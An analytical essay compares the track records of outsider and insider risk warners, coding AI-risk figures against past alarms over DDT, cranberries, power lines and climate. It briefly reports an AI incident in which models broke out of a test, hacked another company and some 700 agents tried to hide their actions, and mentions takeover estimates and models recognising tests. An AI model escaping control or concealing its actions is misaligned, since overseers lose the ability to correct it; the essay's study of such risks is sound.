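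Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts on how well they know safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with published papers or at least a year's professional experience, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on safety. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from safety research, and their agreement with nine statements about the risks of AI.

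Most respondents did not know the basic safety concept of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents, and 70 per cent of academics, had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue what people want.

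The respondents who knew least tended to be the least worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, a weak link that accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. The differences on particular statements look larger. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

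Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The survey can't show this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. In one part of it, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings, and found no significant change in their views. This is slight evidence against the idea, because some change would be likely if ignorance were the main cause. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

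Both groups had gaps in their knowledge, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less machine learning than the rest. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply, and the safety fellowship that paid for the study also supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

Many machine-learning researchers at least partly share the concern. In Field's sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also thought such risks were overstated. He cites a much larger survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, in which roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10 per cent.

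Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a different group. They defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge of how to identify, assess or address the harms of AI, which in effect treats AI risk as the responsible field. Their 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. In this procedure, called a Delphi study, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and could change their own answers. Each expert estimated probabilities only for the risks they knew about.

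The experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if governments and companies carried on as they were, and at 12 per cent with practical, cost-effective safety measures. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The dangerous capabilities category also covered people who misuse AI on purpose. The nearest match to the AI warning is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the experts put that risk at about 17 per cent without the measures and 9 per cent with them.

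Saeri and colleagues caution that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Their figures are good evidence of what people who work on AI's harms believe, but not of whether AI researchers as a whole agree. The definition of an expert excluded anyone who had never worked on the subject, including any who thought it unimportant.

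There is a reasonable argument against each candidate for the relevant field. People who gave the warning largely founded AI safety, so a coder who chooses that field makes them insiders without looking at their biographies. AI development is also a questionable choice, because skill at building AI does not make somebody good at foreseeing its effects on the world. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their site that disagreement this deep is a sign of an immature field. That supports entering "none", as for Mendel, although deep disagreement would also be expected if the danger were merely speculative.

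### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He posted that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and more than 110 million people saw the post. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure they were under. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

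Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

On the same day, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. By mid-November he described the risk of an AI takeover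 in the next year as nearer 10 per cent than 1, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

The heads of the companies joined in within days. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, listed loss of control among the serious risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress in what AI can do. In January he had distanced himself from the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, whose language reminded him of religion or science fiction (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could go "very badly" (ABC11, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026).

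In 2001 the warning came from a self-taught writer with a website, and by 2026 people inside the companies were giving it. Many of these insiders were worried before they had the jobs, so they did not all come round after looking at the evidence as insiders. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, and in 2017 he told an interviewer that he could see no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. If a coder classifies people by the position they held when they first gave a documented warning, some of the insiders of 2026 become outsiders.

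Hinton and Bengio are better evidence that working on AI can lead an insider to warn about it, since both were already at the top of the field when they changed their minds. The companies' staff also disagree among themselves. Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* that when an earlier group of researchers left or raised concerns in February 2026, most people at these companies remained confident that they could steer the technology.

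### Does a job at an AI company make a warning more believable?

People inside the laboratories see systems that nobody else has tested, and know how their colleagues handle them. They also receive salaries and shares from companies whose value depends on people believing that AI is very powerful. In September 2026 Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", which makes a product seem impressive by warning that it might end the world. The sceptics described in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suspected that AI companies' warnings in general were marketing of this kind.

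Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. It had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity. That warning is poor evidence for either side, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks and their lawyers would usually rather list too many than too few.

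In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Ball notes that the incident was already public, so citing it took no inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10 per cent. In Ball's view, talk of extinction distracts from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, and may work as salesmanship even when nobody intends it to.

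In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the public's habit of assuming that the people who make a technology know best. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years.

Ball is right that Coxon had little private evidence. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure would do in future. He did say that, at work every day, he saw models recognise when someone was testing them. But his main claim was a forecast, whereas the data scientist at Equifax knew of a particular weakness that people outside the company could not see. Hubinger, by contrast, leads the team that would have to write the plan he said was missing, so his job makes him a very good witness on that point but a much weaker one on the probability of extinction.

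The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that some people made sacrifices to give them. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI in the same post. An AI company that delayed a training run would also be making a sacrifice, since its competitors could catch up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards the principles he proposes for AI legislation. However, Karpf (2026) observed in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was very concerned but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock listing, which went ahead in November.

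Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, and Coxon's are strong evidence. They do little to answer Ball, who conceded from the start that the warners are sincere but doubts their judgement. The charge that the warnings are marketing also fits some of them better than others. "We have no plan" would be a strange way to market a company that sells itself on safety. Amodei's essays suit Anthropic's interests much better, since they describe a danger and present Anthropic as the company that handles it carefully.

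The companies also do not speak for the people who warn about AI but do not work for them. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

### Foundations and political parties

Anyone who distrusts a warning because an AI company pays the person giving it should also consider who funds other warnings. Private donors paid for Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes, and foundations still support much of the work on AI safety. These donors mostly gave because they already believed AI was dangerous, and a safety group that said the danger was small might well lose its grants. This is a milder version of the problem with Andrew Wakefield, whose funders wanted a particular answer.

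Whether a warner counts as an outsider by funding also depends on which field is treated as responsible. A philanthropic grant makes the warner an outsider if that field is AI research, but an insider if it is AI safety, where foundations are among the normal funders.

Foundations also fund critics of the warning. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer, founded a research institute in 2021 with grants from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Her funders care about those harms, so their money gives her the same kind of stake.

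Party politics is harder to code because there is little evidence about individual warners. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, responded to Coxon's post by proposing a ban on superintelligence. The Trump administration has been keen to beat China in AI, and in October 2025 its adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour the company. Both men had reasons unconnected with the evidence, because Sanders wants to restrain large companies and the administration does not want to slow down American ones.

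None of this shows what politics Coxon, Hubinger or Hinton hold, and their warnings can't count as evidence of their politics. Many early Anthropic employees belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. The rule allows this kind of association, but the coder would still need documents showing that it set a particular person apart from the officials who decide.

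### The sceptics under the same rules

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is an insider by every test except familiarity with AI safety. When he spoke to Ford in 2018, he was a professor at New York University and the chief AI scientist at Facebook. He said that the desire to take over the world was correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. Facebook had a commercial interest in light regulation, so a critic who dismisses Hubinger because of his employer should also worry about LeCun's.

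Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the world's AI, has called Amodei's warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Huang is an engineer with a master's degree and does not do AI research. A slowdown would cost his company a lot of money.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is an insider by credentials and field but does not work at an AI company. In June 2023 she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a public debate about whether AI threatens human existence. Gebru also has a doctorate in the field, and she co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI until 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, studies how computers process language, so she is at most partly an outsider by field. In 2023 she and Gebru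 criticised the attention to hypothetical dangers in the letter that Bengio had signed.

Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The complaint is fair, since reporters treated a job at Anthropic as a qualification for predicting extinction. But it also counts against Ball, a writer with a doctorate in physics, who is further from AI research than Coxon is.

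Some sceptics come from the disciplines that study technology in society. In *AI going rogue?* (2025), for example, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil call for less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI fits into existing institutions. Other sceptics work on security. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News that he had not seen a compelling argument for how an existential catastrophe could happen. Judging by discipline, a security researcher may be better qualified than a machine-learning professor to assess whether an AI could break out and stay out.

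### The AI codings

The table gives each person's position at the date shown. It leaves out political stance because it would be "unknown" for nearly everyone except Wiener. Coxon counts as inside an AI company because he resigned and warned in the same post. Hinton had left Google shortly before he began to speak out.

| Person | Credentials | Field: AI research | Field: AI safety | Employment: university or government | Employment: AI company | Funding |
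|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Inside | Not applicable | Not applicable | Inside | Not applicable | Inside |
| Wiener, 1960 | Inside | Partly outside | Not applicable | Inside | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Good, 1965 (no warning) | Inside | Partly outside | Not applicable | Inside | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Outside | Outside | Not applicable | Outside | Outside | Outside |
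| Bostrom, 2002 | Partly outside | Outside | Not applicable | Inside | Outside | Unknown |
| Russell, 2014 | Inside | Inside | Partly outside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Hinton, 2023 | Inside | Inside | Outside | Partly outside | Partly outside | Inside |
| Bengio, 2023 | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Coxon, 2026 | Unknown | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
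| Hubinger, 2026 | Unknown | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Christiano, 2026 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Partly outside | Unknown |
| Amodei, 2026 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Altman, 2026 | Outside | Partly outside | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Bengio, 2018 (rejected the warning) | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
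| LeCun, 2018 (rejected the warning) | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Mitchell, 2023 (rejected the warning) | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Unknown |
| Gebru, 2023 (rejected the warning) | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Bender, 2023 (rejected the warning) | Inside | Partly outside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Unknown |
| Huang, 2026 (rejected the warning) | Outside | Partly outside | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |

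Everyone in the table who rejected the warning was outside AI safety, which is nearly true by definition because few people join a field whose main concern they think is mistaken. If AI research is counted as the responsible field instead, the only clear outsiders are Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and both warned. But the table includes only famous people, so it can't show how common either view is among insiders.

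The table has no column for who was right, because nobody can say yet whether the warning is true. No AI has caused a catastrophe of the kind the warners describe, and the dates they gave have not passed. The incident at Hugging Face bears on only part of the claim. According to ABC11, about 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, which looks like an escape from control. Ball reports Mitchell's reply that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and mistakenly left a route to the internet open, and that its staff could have stopped the system at any time if they had been watching.

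Time alone may not show whether the warning was right either. If humanity is still alive in 2036, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent will look worse, but an event with a 10 per cent chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is just as hard to refute, since "could" allows for a safe decade. And if people prevent the catastrophe by slowing down, the warning may look like a false alarm, as the warnings about pollution do. Until someone can tell whether the AI warning was right, it can't change the hit rate of outsiders or insiders.

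## How does the track record of outsiders change with the definition?

The warnings of the 1950s and 1960s are old enough to check. Allan Mazur, who trained as an engineer and became a sociologist, made the best count so far of which were true and which were false. In his 2004 book, he found 18 of 31 warnings valid. But he did not sort the warners by any of the five dimensions, so his results do not directly show how often outsiders were right.

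### Mazur's 31 warnings

Mazur took his cases from an older list. In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news reports about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They chose 45 for detailed study and published them in 1977. They wanted a representative set but followed no strict criteria. They left out routine transport accidents and industrial fires, unsafe working conditions, and nearly everything to do with national security. Mazur re-examined cases including DDT, asbestos, X-rays, the contraceptive pill and the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG), according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), the notice for a seminar he gave.

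The list's main advantage is its age. According to Resources, Mazur wanted old cases because new knowledge since 1977 had changed people's judgement of many of them. Lawless can't have picked those cases for how they turned out. Clarke and Eddy, by contrast, started from disasters that had already happened.

Mazur decided for himself which warnings had proved true. He expected critics to object that any such verdict is a political choice, because experts disagree about nearly every alarm, often along political lines. This objection is unconvincing for thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, but somewhat convincing for food additives.

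He then grouped the warnings by where the press got them. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health threats. Heavy publicity made no difference to how often warnings were true, even when the sources or journalists had worked hard to get it.

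The size of the gap between sources is less certain than its direction. The summary of Mazur's research grant on Grantome, a database of American grants, describes a plan to search the cases for "hallmarks" of true warnings. If someone tries several possible hallmarks on the same 31 cases, the best one will probably look better than it is, so the result needs to be tested on a different set of warnings.

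Mazur's finding also doesn't compare outsiders with insiders, because the less reliable group combines government officials, who are insiders by employment on most codings, with citizen advocates, who are usually outsiders. The finding is that ordinary research was more reliable than announcements by officials and campaigners, which could hold even if the campaigners were right more often than the officials.

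### Rachel Carson as a test

Mazur counts Carson as a citizen despite her scientific training. Her warning about birds was right, since DDT thinned the eggshells of eagles and falcons, and their numbers recovered after governments restricted DDT. Her warning about human cancer is less certain. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency called DDT a probable cause of cancer in people, based on limited evidence from studies of people.

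The 18 true and 13 false warnings could be divided between the sources in many ways. The division below is an invented example that assumes every warning came from one of the two groups. It fits both the totals and the finding that research reports were right more than twice as often.

| Invented division of the 31 | True | False | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 13 | 3 | 81% |
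| Officials and citizen advocates | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Suppose that DDT is one of the five true warnings in the lower row. If a coder counts Carson as a scientist because of her training, the research group's hit rate rises to 14 of 17 (82 per cent) and the other group's falls to 4 of 14 (29 per cent). Moving this one famous case barely changes the rates and makes Mazur's finding slightly stronger.

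But a coder who moves Carson to the research group because of her scientific training has to apply the same rule to everyone. Some of the false alarms must also have come from people with scientific degrees who worked for an agency or a campaign. If three of the ten false alarms in the lower row move up along with Carson, the research group is right in 14 of 20 cases (70 per cent) and the others in 4 of 11 (36 per cent), so research reports are no longer quite twice as reliable.

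Carson was fully an outsider by employment and partly one by credentials. She was also an outsider by funding, because she lived on her royalties, and partly one by field, because she had trained as a biologist but worked as a writer.

Carson's political stance is harder to code. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, traces the ideas in *Silent Spring* to two protest movements of the 1950s, one on the left against nuclear weapons tests because of the fallout, and one on the right against adding fluoride to drinking water. Both objected that distant leaders were exposing whole populations to small doses of a poison without asking them. Carson often compared pesticides with fallout and never with fluoride, although she wrote about drinking water. A coder can't use those comparisons to put her on the left, because *Silent Spring* is itself the warning, so her entry has to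 be "unknown".

### Cranberries and power lines

The ozone and climate warnings that have been settled were all true, so a comparison needs some false alarms.

On 9 November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, Arthur Flemming, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, announced that some cranberries from Washington and Oregon contained traces of aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused thyroid tumours in rats. He advised people not to buy cranberries if they couldn't tell whether they were safe. Sales collapsed, and the government later paid the growers millions of dollars in compensation. Later research suggested that the chemical causes tumours only at doses high enough to disturb the thyroid, far above the amount in a serving of cranberry sauce.

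Flemming was a lawyer who had run a university. If toxicology is the responsible field, he was an outsider by credentials and field, but as a cabinet member he was an insider by employment, funding and politics. If the warners were instead the government scientists whose results he announced, the scare came from insiders on all five dimensions.

The power line warning began in 1979, when Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* that children in Denver who had died of cancer were more likely than others to have lived near wiring that carried high currents. They estimated the current from the appearance of the wires outside each house and did not measure the magnetic field indoors. The journalist Paul Brodeur made the claim famous in *The New Yorker* ten years later. In 1997, a large US National Cancer Institute study that measured the fields found little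 evidence of a link with leukaemia.

Wertheimer had a doctorate in psychology and had moved into epidemiology. By most accounts she did the Denver study on her own initiative and without a grant. That makes her an insider by credentials, partly an outsider by field, and an outsider by funding. Her tie to a university seems to have been loose, so her entry for employment is "partly outside". Brodeur, the publicist, would be an outsider by credentials and field as well.

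Researchers disagree about whether the cranberry and power-line alarms were false. Resources calls the cranberry alarm false in its account of Mazur's book. The book's publisher, Resources for the Future Press, states that research does not support the claim that transmission lines cause a noticeable increase in leukaemia. Hansen and Tickner, however, put both subjects among the cases where "the jury is still out". This is defensible for power lines, because pooled data from many studies showed about twice the usual rate of leukaemia among the very few children who lived in the strongest fields, though bias in choosing the comparison families may explain the difference. The table below counts both alarms as false.

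### The hit rates

The table lists only people who gave a warning, so it leaves out Callendar, Lovelock and Seitz. Revelle and Keeling count once because they worked on the same report. The warnings about supersonic aircraft are "unsettled" because nobody flew the large fleets that would have tested them. The warnings from the two people who warned about AI have no outcome yet. Hinton's field is AI research.

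| Warning | Credentials | Field | Employment | Funding | Political stance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemming, cranberries, 1959 | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | False |
| Carson, DDT, 1962 | Partly outside | Partly outside | Outside | Outside | Unknown | True |
| Revelle's group, climate, 1965 | Inside | Partly outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | True |
| Train, aircraft, 1970 | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unsettled |
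| McDonald, aircraft, 1971 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | Partly outside | Unsettled |
| Johnston, aircraft, 1971 | Inside | Partly outside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | Unsettled |
| Crutzen, aircraft, 1971 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | Unsettled |
| Rowland and Molina, CFCs, 1974 | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | True |
| Exxon's scientists, climate, 1977 | Inside | Partly outside | Outside | Outside | Unknown | True |
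| Charney's panel, climate, 1979 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | True |
| Wertheimer, power lines, 1979 | Inside | Partly outside | Partly outside | Outside | Unknown | False |
| Farman and colleagues, ozone hole, 1985 | Partly outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | True |
| Hansen, climate, 1988 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | True |
| Yudkowsky, AI, 2001 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Unknown | Not yet known |
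| Hinton, AI, 2023 | Inside | Inside | Partly outside | Inside | Unknown | Not yet known |

Nine of these warnings have an outcome, and seven of those nine were true. The next table gives the hit rate of the outsiders among the nine, counting only entries marked "outside". The cases are few and were chosen, so the table shows how a definition can change the hit rate but does not estimate how often outsiders are right.

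| Outsider by | Outsiders with a known outcome | Outsiders' hit rate | Everyone else's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Flemming (false) | 0 of 1 = 0% | 7 of 8 = 88% |
| Field | Flemming (false), Rowland and Molina (true) | 1 of 2 = 50% | 6 of 7 = 86% |
| Employment | Carson (true), Exxon's scientists (true) | 2 of 2 = 100% | 5 of 7 = 71% |
| Funding | Carson (true), Exxon's scientists (true), Wertheimer (false) | 2 of 3 = 67% | 5 of 6 = 83% |
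| Political stance | None | No rate | No rate |

Across the same nine warnings, outsiders' hit rate is zero, 50, 67 or 100 per cent, depending on how outsiders are defined. They did better than everyone else when defined by employment, and worse when defined by credentials, field or funding. Someone who wanted to praise or dismiss outsiders could therefore quote an accurate figure by choosing the definition that suits them.

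The treatment of borderline cases matters as much as the choice of column. If "partly outside" counts as outside, the outsiders by credentials are Flemming, Carson and Farman's team, and two of the three were right. Four of six were right by field, and two of three by employment and by funding, so all four rates are 67 per cent. The likelihood ratio is also the same in all four columns, at 0.57. By funding, for example, outsiders gave two of the seven true warnings and one of the two false ones, so the ratio is (2/7) ÷ (1/2). This agreement is an accident of small numbers, but a researcher who had tried only the looser rule might have thought the result robust.

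Small changes to the cases have large effects as well:

- If the biologists who counted the dead birds represent the DDT warning, Carson drops out of the outsiders, and the hit rate by funding falls from 67 per cent to 50.
- If a coder insists on a doctorate and enters Carson as "outside" by credentials, the rate in that column rises from zero to 50 per cent.
- If the four warnings about aircraft count as true, the rate by field rises from 50 per cent to 67. If they count as false, it falls to 33.
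- If cranberries and power lines are undecided, as Hansen and Tickner hold, no false warnings remain and every hit rate that anyone can calculate is 100 per cent.

A single extra case could do the same. In 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He cited a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. The collider has since run without causing such a disaster. Counting him as an outsider would cut the rate from 100 to 67 per cent when outsiders are defined by employment, and from 67 to 50 per cent when they are defined by funding.

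### The empty column

The table gives no hit rate for political outsiders because it contains only one, McDonald, whose warning nobody can score. The two protest movements that Mazur compared with *Silent Spring* provide a little evidence about how often political outsiders are right.

The opponents of nuclear testing, whose best-known scientist was Linus Pauling, were political outsiders to the Eisenhower administration. They were broadly right about the harm. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from the Nevada tests would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the United States.

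The first opponents of fluoridation were conservative citizen groups in Wisconsin, who thought that putting a chemical in everybody's water was a step towards socialism. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001) reviews the evidence. In 1993, a National Research Council committee reviewed more than 50 studies and found no credible evidence that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer. The best-known claim that it does came from John Yiamouyiannis, who compared death rates in American cities without properly adjusting for residents' age, race and sex. Cities with older populations have more cancer, whether or not their water is fluoridated.

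If the warning about fallout counts as true and the warning about fluoride and cancer as false, political outsiders were right in one of two cases. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they are useful to compare because, according to Mazur, the two movements' arguments were almost interchangeable. He writes that intellectuals nevertheless looked down on the opponents of fluoride as they never did on the opponents of nuclear testing or DDT. He suggests the reason may have been that the opponents of fluoride lived further from the country's intellectual centres.

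The opponents of fluoride also had a better case in 1951 than their reputation suggests. Health officials had done little more than compare towns with different natural levels of fluoride and examine children in one experimental city after three or four years. Mazur calls it reckless to have promoted fluoridation nationwide on that evidence. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, about twice the level American officials recommend, tend to have lower IQs. A coder who scored the warning in 2001 by its claim about cancer and another who scores it in 2026 by the claim that small doses may harm people might disagree about whether the same protesters were right.

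### Which past cases do the AI warners resemble?

People who compare the AI warning to past cases usually choose one case. The codings allow a slightly more careful comparison, because each column groups an AI warner with all the past warners who have the same entry. The fractions below are the share of those past warners who were right.

| Dimension | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hinton, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
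| Credentials | Flemming (0 of 1) | Revelle's group, Rowland and Molina, Exxon's scientists, Charney's panel, Wertheimer, Hansen (5 of 6) |
| Field | Flemming, Rowland and Molina (1 of 2) | Charney's panel, Farman's team, Hansen (3 of 3) |
| Employment | Carson, Exxon's scientists (2 of 2) | Wertheimer (0 of 1) |
| Funding | Carson, Exxon's scientists, Wertheimer (2 of 3) | Flemming, Revelle's group, Rowland and Molina, Charney's panel, Farman's team, Hansen (5 of 6) |
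| Political stance | Unknown | Unknown |

Yudkowsky is grouped with the secretary who scared people off cranberries if outsiders are defined by credentials, and with Rachel Carson if they are defined by employment. Neither grouping depends on what he argues. Hinton has one bad match because he was an emeritus professor who had just left Google, and so was coded as "partly outside". If a coder counted emeritus professors as members of the university, Hinton would move into a group that was right five times out of six, though his retirement status can't have made his warning less likely to be true.

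Hinton's match by field also depends on which field is responsible. If it is AI safety rather than AI research, he is grouped with Flemming and with Rowland and Molina instead of with Hansen and Charney, and the figure falls from three of three to one of two.

Guy Callendar is the only person in the three cases who matches Yudkowsky on all four of the dimensions that anyone can code, but he is not in the table because he welcomed the warming he predicted. If he counted as a true warner, the outsiders' hit rate would rise from zero to 50 per cent when outsiders are defined by credentials, from 50 to 67 by field, and from 67 to 75 by funding. The most favourable precedent for Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether a claim counts as a warning when its author welcomes the effect.

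The AI company staff who gave warnings in 2026 most resemble Exxon's scientists, since both worked for the industry whose product they warned about. Exxon's scientists were right about warming, but they warned only their managers, whereas Anthropic's chief executive publishes essays about the dangers of his product. Comparing them by employer misses that difference, though most people would think it mattered.

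### Vindicated outsiders and forgotten ones

All of these figures come from cases that somebody remembered. People tell stories about outsiders who were right because they are good stories, but they rarely have a reason to mention an amateur who warned of something that never happened.

In the invented world of 100 warnings used earlier, 12 of the 72 outsiders' warnings were true (17 per cent), as were 8 of the 28 insiders' warnings (29 per cent). Suppose that historians record half of the true warnings and a tenth of the false ones, whoever gave them. The record then contains 6 true and 6 false warnings from outsiders, and 4 true and 2 false warnings from insiders. Both hit rates are now much too high, at 50 and 67 per cent. But the likelihood ratio is still 0.8, as in the full table, because a warning's chance of being recorded depended only on whether it was true.

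Now suppose that historians are especially likely to remember outsiders who were right and to forget outsiders who were wrong. They record all 12 outsiders who were right but only 4 of the 8 insiders who were. Among those who were wrong, they record 3 of the 60 outsiders and 2 of the 20 insiders. Outsiders now seem to be right 12 times out of 15 (80 per cent) and insiders 4 times out of 6 (67 per cent). The likelihood ratio rises to 1.25, so being an outsider appears to be evidence that a warner is right, when it is actually evidence that the warner is wrong.

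The real record is probably biased in this way, though nobody can say by how much. Its hit rates are nearly useless as they stand, but the likelihood ratio would still be usable if people forgot insiders and outsiders at the same rate. The table above does not meet that condition either, since Carson was chosen for it because people disagree about whether she was an outsider.

Mazur's list also omits warnings that never reached the newspapers, because his cases were all public controversies. A reviewer for the library magazine *Choice*, quoted by Resources for the Future Press, noted that no comparable study exists of warnings that people neither heeded nor hyped and that later proved true. There is also no such study of quiet warnings that proved false, which must be far more numerous.

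The track record also depends on who compiles the list of warnings. Bayesian Investor thought Clarke and Eddy chose their warnings better than average but was not convinced that they had explained how. Without an explanation, nobody else can repeat the selection. For the warnings that were still unresolved when their book came out, Clarke and Eddy relied mostly on scientists associated with prestigious universities, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher for the US National Defense University. If those warnings come true, most will count as successes for insiders.

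By contrast, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* collects alarms that the council thinks baseless, beginning with the cranberry scare. The council has taken money from chemical and food companies. Its list is useful for finding false alarms, but neither it nor Clarke and Eddy's list can be used to calculate a hit rate.

### What Hansen and Tickner counted

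Hansen and Tickner's review for the European Environment Agency set out to collect false alarms. The agency's first volume on early warnings contained only cases in which governments had failed to act on a real danger. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

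Of the 88 cases, 28 were classed as real risks and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no government had acted. In 7, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by looking at one type of cancer and ignoring another. Another 6 were trade-offs, where reducing one danger would have increased another. The remaining 4 were false positives.

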